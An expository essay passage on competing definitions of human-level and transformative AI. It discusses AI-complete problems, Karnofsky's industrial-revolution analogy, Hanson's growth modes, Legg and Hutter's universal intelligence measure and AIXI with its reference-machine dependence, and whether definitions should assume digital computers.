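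Morris and colleagues' objection concerns the attributes, and the definition would lose very little without them. A machine that could replace human intelligence throughout industry would matter just as much if it were simpler than a brain, and nobody would need to estimate the brain's computing power to recognise one.

Gubrud's purpose supports this reading. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he worried that a fully automated system of military production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because each would feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up first. That danger depends on whether machines can take over production, not on how they work.

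### "AI-complete" problems

Computer scientists sometimes call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving AI as a whole. The name comes from "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for them all.

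For example, a problem about timetabling exams can be translated into one about colouring dots. Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three sessions so that no student has two at once. Each exam becomes a dot, and a line joins any two exams that share a student. If the dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, the exams of each colour can share a session. Any fast method for colouring dots is therefore also a fast method for timetabling exams.

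The term "AI-complete" borrows from NP-completeness the idea that a solution to one problem yields solutions to all the others. Machine translation was a popular candidate. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a program has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "it", which requires knowing which object is too big. This example shows that translation requires some common sense, but not that a program able to translate could also plan a week or run a company.

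Mathematicians have proved that NP-complete problems can be converted into one another, but nobody has proved anything similar for AI-complete problems. The evidence from language models is mixed. They translate well but still miscount coffee mugs, so solving translation did not solve everything else. However, the training methods that made them good at translation also made them good at programming, which suggests that the two problems have something in common.

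Conversation is a better candidate because anyone can turn a written task into a conversation by asking the other party to do it. If a machine could stand in for any expert, for as long as a determined questioner liked, it could do any written task that an expert can do. This is a real translation from one problem to another, but it doesn't cover physical work, and five minutes of small talk would be far too limited a test.

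### Outdoing an organisation

Definitions of superintelligence also compare it with something known. The highest level in Morris and colleagues' scheme requires a system to outperform every individual human. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), raises the standard to outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. An AI system may run as millions of copies at once, and comparing it with a group avoids having to decide whether the copies are one individual or many. The definition leaves the system's internal organisation open.

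Organisations are a difficult standard for superintelligence because they keep getting more capable. With good enough tools, a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by fixing the comparison as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to do reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, that means doing more than 200,000 years of human work in one year.

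Nobody can run this experiment, but historical cases can serve as rough substitutes. If a large research field worked on a problem throughout the 2010s without solving it, and an AI system then solved it in a few months, the system would have met the standard for that problem. Showing that a system meets the standard for "virtually all tasks" would take a great many such cases.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no baseline year. A system would be superintelligent if help from a large group of people didn't improve its performance. They prefer the fixed baseline, partly because the alternative may be a much higher standard. People who work with AI can keep contributing something for a long time. But the alternative seems easier to test, because researchers could give the system the same problems with and without human help.

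### Comparable to the industrial revolution

The definition of transformative AI compares its effects with those of earlier technologies. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he thought both permanently changed the nature of civilisation and were largely driven by new technologies and ideas. To qualify, AI has to bring about a transition at least comparable to those revolutions, but the definition leaves open how the AI works and whether it has anything like human consciousness. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might qualify even if it could do little else.

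Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that Karnofsky's organisation used "comparable" to mean a much larger change than many people assume. Many take the word to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

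Karnofsky knew that his definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- it could do everything human scientists need to do to develop a technology that later becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers;
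- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Only the condition about jobs is a benchmark, because the other two still depend on what counts as a comparable transition. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the detailed definition would probably meet the original.

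Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to reduce the confusion by separating three levels of change. Nuclear weapons transformed one important area of life, electricity changed many parts of the economy, and the industrial revolution altered the course of civilisation. All three changes were practically irreversible, which they consider essential to any transformation. Removing electricity now, for instance, would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. With separate levels, a forecaster can say AI will be as important as electricity without implying that it will be as important as the industrial revolution.

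Other writers draw different analogies with the Industrial Revolution. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes AI as extending automation to mental work, as mechanisation extended it to physical work, and predicts that workers will lose jobs before most people benefit. Genewein and colleagues focus on falling costs. If the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of four each year, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $1\text{ billion}/4^6 \approx \$244{,}000$ in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", and it could happen even if AI never became more capable than it is now.

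"AI will be like the industrial revolution" can therefore be a claim about the size of the change, the type of work, the order of the harms and benefits, or the price. Today's systems already fit the claim about the type of work, since they automate some mental tasks, but this isn't evidence that they meet Karnofsky's standard.

### Whatever comes next

Some analogies define a target as the next member of a series without specifying how it will work. These can be called "successor targets". The past members alone don't determine the next one, but such targets are tempting because those members are well known.

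Take the series 2, 4, 8. If each number is double the last, the next is 16. If the gaps go up by two each time, the next is 14. The formula

$$f(n) = 2^n + c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

gives 2, 4 and 8 for every value of $c$, because the second term is zero when $n$ is 1, 2 or 3. The fourth number is $16 + 6c$, which can be anything at all. "The next number" has an answer only after someone has stated the rule.

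The next machine in a series also depends on how the series is ordered. If the abacus, the mechanical calculator and the electronic computer are ordered by speed, the next machine could be a faster computer. If they are ordered by how little preparation each new job takes, the next might be a machine that learns jobs without a new program, which is close to what people mean by AGI.

The industrial revolution belongs to several series at once. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two of them, and Muehlhauser mentions another.

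| Series | Members so far | The next one |
|---|---|---|
| Production revolutions | agricultural, industrial | another change in the nature of civilisation |
| Industrial revolutions | first, second, third | the "fourth industrial revolution" |
| Technological transformations since 1770 | five, from steam power to computers and the internet | a sixth group of technologies |

The choice of series affects the expected date as well as the size of the change. The five technological transformations began in 1770, 1825, 1860, 1930 and about 1980, on average roughly 52 years apart, so if the pattern continued, a sixth would begin in the early 2030s. There have been only two production revolutions in about 10,000 years, far too few to suggest a date for a third.

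### The next growth mode

The economist Robin Hanson stated and quantified the property that orders his sequence. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the last two million years. In his preferred model, the economy has passed through three "growth modes", each with its own steady growth rate. He treats the much slower growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting, the first of the three.

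| Mode | Time the economy takes to double | Halvings of that time since the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 7.3 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.9 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 7.2 |

The last column is remarkably steady. If the next mode brings another $k$ halvings, the economy will double every

$$\frac{6.3}{2^k} \text{ years}.$$

The three past values of $k$ give doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson admits it is hard to see how an economy could grow so fast, but points out that farming and industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

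Hanson's other model adds four growth curves together and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. By the same reasoning, it gives the next mode a doubling time of 18 days to four years. To estimate when that mode will arrive, he needs another assumption, such as that the economy grows by a similar factor during each mode. The dates range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on how he measures growth. Two of the dates from his preferred model, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The timing is therefore much less trustworthy than the general idea of a faster mode.

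Even the general idea depends on seeing history as a sequence of modes. Some researchers have instead fitted a single curve of constantly accelerating growth, which has no separate modes and so no next one. Hanson's version of that curve fits less well than his sequence of modes, with an average error of 10%, and it reaches infinity in 2004. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity rises by a steady amount each year, as from 100 to 102 to 104, so its percentage growth slows. Continuing their series would therefore give slower growth, but their evidence doesn't refute Hanson, because it concerns productivity and not total output over two million years. The data are also poor. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* points out that any curve fits the record, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, unless one first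 specifies what kind of errors to allow.

A successor target could also be reached without AI. Hanson mentions both computers that replace most human labour and nanotechnology as possible causes of the next growth mode. If factories that could copy themselves made the economy double every month while people still did all the thinking, the next mode would have arrived without human-level AI. Transformative AI avoids this problem because its definition requires AI to be the cause.

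### Analogies compared with benchmarks

Analogies tend to age better than benchmarks. Karnofsky's main definition needs no changes after ten years of enormous change in AI, while one of the Metaculus questions depends on a chatbot competition that no longer takes place. Analogies are also harder to game. Developers can train a model on puzzles like those in a test, whereas meeting Karnofsky's definition would require AI to cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

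The drawback of defining AI by analogy with the industrial revolution is that it is hard to say when such an event has happened, even in hindsight. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the British industrial revolution from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. Of Hanson's two models, one has the industrial mode coming to dominate the world economy in 1903 and the other in 2020. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. But Muehlhauser explains that the transition need only be more or less "locked in" by then, not visible, so people in 2036 could disagree about whether it had happened.

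A forecaster can reply that vague targets may still have measurable signs. METR's *AGI* mentions definitions based on economic effects, including one that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year, which its notes trace to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* uses a figure of 30%, and lists as an objection that this is far outside anything yet observed. Growth at a yearly rate $g$ doubles the economy in

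$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, so it is possible to compare these thresholds with Hanson's modes.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 15 years | the world economy when Hanson wrote |
| 10% | 7.3 years | Nadella's threshold |
| 11.6% | 6.3 years | the industrial mode at full speed, in Hanson's preferred model |
| 19% | 4 years | the slowest next mode in his other model |
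| 30% | 2.6 years | explosive growth |

If Hanson's preferred model is right, growth could pass 10% because the industrial mode had reached full speed, without a new mode or any contribution from AI. A threshold of 30% would exclude that case but miss the slowest of his possible next modes. A threshold of about 15% would separate the two cases, although the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, given how differently the two models fit the same history.

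Economic growth is also the wrong sign for some kinds of transformation. Karnofsky's definition includes AI that transforms the world through surveillance or weapons, and the economy of such a world might not grow quickly. Growth can also lag behind a transformation, because an economy takes time to reorganise around a new technology.

These are reasons to use several signs and to keep them separate from the target. Someone who defines human-level AI by analogy can replace a bad sign and keep the same target, whereas a benchmark that turns out to be too easy has to be redefined. Bets and contracts don't allow this, because both sides have to agree on the sign beforehand. A forecaster could then give two probabilities, one that world growth passes 15% by a certain year and another that, if it does, AI will have been the main cause.

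## Can the target be defined mathematically, without reference to people?

All the definitions so far depend on people. Benchmarks need human scores or human jobs to set the pass mark, and the analogies compare AI with brains, organisations or events in human history. Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formula that could score a person, a dog or a program on the same scale.

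Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of that phrase an exact meaning.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and then picks its next action. The reward takes the place of instructions. A trainer can use treats to teach a dog a task without explaining it in words, and the same method works for a program that has no language.

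In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and a good agent will learn to guess two.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect:

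$$V(\pi, \mu) = \text{expected value of } (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is the environment, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at each step. The total may never exceed 1, so that a long game does not count for more than a short one. The coin game would meet this condition if the prizes were ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guessed one head would then have an expected total of ½.

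Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment a computer could simulate, including those with random elements. This covers chess, mazes and probably the physical world, since no known law of physics prevents a computer from simulating it. There are infinitely many such environments, so the formula cannot weight them all equally.

### Why simple environments count for more

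Many rules fit any short series of numbers, but most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 because they prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence, and they reward it by giving simpler environments more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given description. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The programs run on one particular universal machine, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and an agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum

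$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu).$$

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

The formula ranks basic agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly, one that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards does better, and one that also plans a step ahead does better still. In one of Legg and Hutter's games, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb up for no reward. Sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting, but only an agent that plans ahead will choose to climb. Deep Blue ranks below even the table-keeping agent because it plays superb chess but misses trivial patterns in everything else.

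Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how an agent works and how much computation it uses. The philosopher Ned Block had used a giant look-up table to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test without intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not mind if an agent worked that way, as long as it did well across a wide range of environments.

### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already devised the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works as follows:

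1. Before it has seen anything, AIXI treats every computable environment as possible and gives each one a starting probability based on $2^{-K}$.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the others.
3. It works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over all the environments, and takes the first action of the best one.

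AIXI needs no separate rule about when to explore, because trying something new is worthwhile whenever the information is likely to increase later rewards enough.

An agent with the highest average score can still fail in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note, so after a few rounds any sensible player will say "yes" every time. On the thirteenth round, without warning, the man shoots anyone who says "yes". Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive, but Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer.

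No computer can calculate AIXI's actions or the exact scores, because no program can work out $K$ in general. Proving that the shortest program for something is 100 bits long requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop, so a researcher who finds a short program usually can't be sure that it is the shortest. AIXI would need such values for infinitely many environments before its first move. Programs can approximate AIXI, and they improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

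### DeepMind's continuum

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote that 2026 report, which places AIXI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

| Point on the continuum | What fixes its position |
|---|---|
| AGI | roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks |
| Expert-level AI | human experts across a broad set of tasks |
| Superintelligence | large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks |
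| Universal AI (AIXI) | the highest possible universal intelligence |

Only the endpoint has a mathematical definition, and the other three positions depend on people. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the universal intelligence score literally, and they give no score for AGI or superintelligence. They think exact thresholds are unnecessary as long as superintelligence is clearly far above AGI. That is reasonable for a report about how AI might get from one to the other, but it does not help a forecaster who needs to know whether AGI has arrived.

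Today's systems are also hard to place on the continuum. AIXI starts with no experience, while a language model has already been trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would either start both with no experience or give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a language model might do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only as the range of tasks grows towards everything computable.

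### The computer inside the definition

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not favour any species or culture, but theirs depends on which computer is chosen as the reference machine. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Environments that involve lists will count for more if the machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, and logic problems will count for more if it resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules.

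Mathematicians often disregard this dependence because it is limited. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to any program. This hardly matters for very long programs. But short programs carry most of the weight in universal intelligence, and a 20-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

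A toy case with two environments shows how this can reverse a ranking. One agent, Counter, is good at a number game, and another, Navigator, is good at a maze.

| | Number game | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Counter's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Navigator's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Program length on machine 1 | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Program length on machine 2 | 4 bits | 2 bits |

On machine 1, the number game has a weight of $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and the maze has a weight of $2^{-4} = 1/16$. The scores are

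$$\text{Counter: } \frac{0.9}{4} + \frac{0.2}{16} \approx 0.24, \qquad \text{Navigator: } \frac{0.3}{4} + \frac{0.8}{16} \approx 0.13.$$

On machine 2 the weights change places:

$$\text{Counter: } \frac{0.9}{16} + \frac{0.2}{4} \approx 0.11, \qquad \text{Navigator: } \frac{0.3}{16} + \frac{0.8}{4} \approx 0.22.$$

Counter's intelligence score is nearly twice Navigator's on the first machine and about half of Navigator's on the second. The two machines could still be almost identical, since machine 2 might be machine 1 with a small addition that only swaps these two programs. In the full formula, infinitely many other environments also contribute to the score, and they could outweigh the swap's effect or add to it.

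Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved how large this effect can be when nothing restricts the choice of machine.

Suppose that an AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine would first move left. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which moving left leads to "hell", with no further reward, and any other first move leads to "heaven", with full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their usual proportions. Under this new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that moves right and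 then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

The theorem also shows that any agent a computer can run, even one that never does anything, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. An AIXI built for a badly chosen machine can also score close to the minimum on an ordinary one. Its initial assumptions lead it to expect that departing from some fixed routine would end all future reward, so it keeps to the routine as long as that yields even a little reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", because what counts as the best agent depends on the machine.

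### Are some machines more natural than others?

Excluding all such contrived machines requires a rule, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely. The machines that came up most often could have counted as natural if the process settled into a stable pattern, but it does not.

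Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Someone then has to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude much. In the heaven and hell example, dividing the other weights by a thousand takes only about ten extra bits per program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that any well-behaved class of machines must not allow arbitrary weights, but it does not identify the natural machines.

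Some researchers doubt that simplicity should determine the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids weights by comparing two agents through an imaginary election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward in it. Because there are infinitely many voters, counting votes isn't enough, and the method needs a rule for which sets of environments form a winning coalition. A free ultrafilter provides such a rule without making any single environment a dictator. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but they also know that nobody can write down a concrete example. Alexander's method therefore replaces the choice of machine with the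 choice of a free ultrafilter, which, unlike a machine, cannot be used to run a test.

### An attempt at a practical test

The best way to defend simple machines is to try one. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* with BF, a programming language with only eight one-character commands. They added a command that produces random symbols and used BF programs as the environments.

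Their method avoids calculating $K$. If a computer generates programs by choosing each bit at random, a particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs automatically appear more often. The score is then an ordinary average over $N$ sampled programs,

$$\text{score} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_N}{N},$$

where $v_1$ is the agent's total reward in one trial with the first program, $v_2$ is its total with the second, and so on. To deal with programs that never stop, Legg and Veness discarded any that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. About 90% stayed within the limit. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

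The experiment covered six agents, most of them tested on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per trial, the agents ranked in the expected order.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | at random |
| Freq | usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | learns how much reward each action eventually brings in each situation |
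| Q(λ) | a more general version of Q(0) |
| HLQ(λ) | the same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation of AIXI |

The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, swapped the order of observation and reward, or allowed more computing time. They describe this as a single data point in favour of simple machines, though they are encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

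The evidence is fairly weak because all the variants were still BF, and none differed from it as much as Lisp differs from Prolog. The agents also nearly formed a sequence, with several extending the one before, so only an unusual machine would reorder them. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, like Counter and Navigator. Trial length did affect the ranking, because MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead when it had fewer turns. Legg and Veness tried to tune it for shorter trials but failed.

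### Where would a person score?

Nobody knows where people would rank on the scale of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but were unsure about more complex ones because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They thought some machine learning algorithms might do better than people.

As part of a research project in Valencia, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same tests to people and to Q-learning, the method behind three of Legg and Veness's agents. One aim of the master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, was to see whether the difference in scores matched the expected difference in intelligence. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning in the project's published experiments. If matching people on this test were enough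 to make a machine human-level, Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989, would qualify.

Legg and Veness suspect the environments caused this result. They were tiny worlds with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. Programs are better suited to such patterns than people are. But universal intelligence also gives most of its weight to small abstract worlds. In the BF test, nearly 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. The shortest were too simple to be interesting, and by 30 symbols many of the environments made no sense to the researchers.

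Human work would have almost no direct effect on the score. Suppose the shortest program that simulates a job, including all the people and objects involved, is 1,000 bits long, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text. Its weight is $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. A million such jobs would still add practically nothing, so an AI could learn to do all of them without visibly changing its score. The Valencia experiments suggest that being able to learn a job doesn't necessarily make something good at simple patterns either, since the people in them did no better than Q-learning, although they could presumably do jobs that it could not.

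Even if researchers measured the average person's score exactly, a machine that matched it might be nothing like a person. On machine 1 in the toy case, a person who averages 0.4 in the number game and 0.8 in the maze scores 0.15 overall. So does a program that averages 0.6 in the number game but can't get through the maze at all. An adult also comes to the test with decades of learning, and by Genewein and colleagues' standard for fair comparisons, a machine should have the same experience first.

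One solution is to give more weight to tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the formula to tasks of present or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer approach would choose a reference machine on which such tasks have short programs. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that agents would meet problems in the test about as often as in real life. Either approach would make the score more relevant to human-level AI, but the definition would again depend on people.

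Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, accepts this and uses language models as reference machines. Hernández-Orallo, who supervised Insa Cabrera's thesis, tests whether AI systems can continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". On a bare machine, the program would have to contain the names of all the countries. A language model needs only an instruction like "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a sequence is

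$$\text{cost of the instruction} + \log_2(\text{number of tokens processed}).$$

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model handles. The less likely the model is to produce an instruction given the sequence, the more bits the instruction takes to encode. An instruction with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The search covers only some of the possible instructions, so one that takes fewer bits may exist.

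The exam starts with 151 generated sequences and keeps those that pass several checks, including a check for equally simple rules that give a different answer. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 sequences remained. Twelve AI systems took the exam, and success rates were lower on harder sequences (rank correlation −0.79). Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference machines. The figures below show the difficulty, in bits, at which each system's estimated success rate falls to one in three.

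| System tested | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283 | 190 | 178 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 244 | 171 | 162 |
| GPT-5 nano | 219 | 131 | 131 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 153 | 105 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 160 | 94 | 125 |

The three reference machines produce mostly the same ranking, which supports the view that sensible machines give similar rankings. But Claude Haiku 4.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on one machine and loses to it on the other two. This may be a real case of the reversal in the toy example or just chance, since each machine's results use a different set of only 32 to 51 sequences. The figures depend heavily on the machine, so "190 bits" means little without naming the model used to measure it. The hardest sequence for Qwen3-8B was 190 bits, so its figures above that are extrapolations.

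No people took this exam, but people could, and their results would show where human level falls on its scale, at least for continuing sequences. The sequences are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, so that level would depend on where the people grew up.

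## Should a definition assume present-day computers?

The reference machine in a mathematical definition is theoretical. Definitions based on tests or jobs depend on computers in a more practical way, because someone has to decide which machines may compete with people and how much time, memory and money they may use.

### Turing's restriction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to let machines built with any engineering technique play the imitation game, to allow machines whose builders can't explain how they work, and to exclude people born in the usual way. These aims conflict. A biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and although this would be remarkable engineering, Turing doubted that anyone would call it constructing a thinking machine. He therefore gave up on allowing every technique and admitted only digital computers.

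Turing argued that this restriction is much milder than it looks. Given the right program, enough storage and enough time, any digital computer can do what any other can. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that used wheels and cards, would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's day, but with enough storage it could have run the same programs. Turing therefore concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers has no theoretical importance.

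Turing also avoided tying the question to the computers of 1950, by asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the game. His forecast was more specific, giving the computers a storage capacity of about $10^9$ bits, roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine. This was probably far too low for the method that eventually worked. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, which won most of its games in 2025, but the older GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

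McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave a similar answer to the question of whether computers are the right kind of machine. He wrote that computers can simulate any other kind of machine. He added that many researchers had invented alternative machines, simulated them on a computer, and come to doubt that they were worth building. Because the industry had spent many billions of dollars making computers faster, another kind of machine would have to be very fast to outperform a program simulating it.

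McCarthy also thought that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for intelligence if people knew how to program them. Today's methods would have been too slow on those machines. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the time, could do about 160 million arithmetic operations per second. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion for each token of text, so a Cray-1 with enough memory would have taken over half an hour per token. A program efficient enough for those computers might exist, but nobody has found one.

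Graphics chips made modern AI practical. Bennett (2025) recounts in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that engineers designed them to do many calculations at once for computer games, and that researchers later adapted them for AI. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that parallel computing has no advantages apart from speed. Graphics chips are still digital computers, so they satisfy Turing's restriction. But a 2007 definition that specified ordinary processors would have excluded the machines that now run language models.

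Turing restricted the kind of device, whereas McCarthy's remark about the 1970s concerns the resource budget, meaning the limits on computation, memory, time, energy or money that a system must work within. A definition can set a resource budget without restricting the kind of device.

### Other kinds of device

Several alternatives to the ordinary digital computer exist, at least in laboratories.

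| Device | Can an ordinary computer imitate it? | What might differ in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer | yes, but perhaps far too slowly | speed on some problems |
| Analogue machine, which uses continuous quantities such as voltages | approximately, as far as anyone knows | speed and energy |
| Brain-like chip, with circuits modelled on neurons | yes if digital, approximately if analogue | energy |
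| Living neurons grown in a dish | unproven | energy, and how easily people can copy it |

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. The most direct way to simulate 50 qubits on an ordinary computer uses $2^{50}$ numbers, about a million billion, and each extra qubit doubles the total. So an ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, but it may take too long to be useful.

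Some computer scientists have proposed a limit on how much slower the ordinary machine can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, one version of this "extended" thesis is that if any device solves a problem in $T$ steps, a Turing machine can solve it in $T^k$ steps, for some fixed $k$ that depends on the problem. Researchers disagree about whether quantum computers refute the thesis. Even if it is true, the Turing machine can be much slower. Suppose both machines do a billion steps per second and the new device needs a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second. If $k$ is 2, the Turing machine takes 17 minutes, and if $k$ is 3, it takes 32 years.

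Analogue machines raise a different problem, because their quantities vary continuously and a digital computer has to round them. Turing replied that an imitation only has to be good enough. He considered the differential analyser, an analogue calculator whose answers are slightly inexact. If asked for the value of π, a digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities. Its answers wouldn't always match the analyser's, but an interrogator would find the two very hard to tell apart.

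### What physics would have to be like

The general claim behind these arguments is the physical Church–Turing thesis, one version of which says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church made a much narrower claim in the 1930s, about the calculations a person can do by following rules. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates the mathematical thesis from the physical one and defends only a modest version of the physical thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects the view that a physical principle of this kind underlies the theory of computation.

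Nobody knows whether the physical thesis is true. In 1981, Pour-El and Richards found that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate, though it is unclear whether those conditions could occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposed computer that would use gravity's effect on time to solve problems no Turing machine can, but neither example is evidence about brains.

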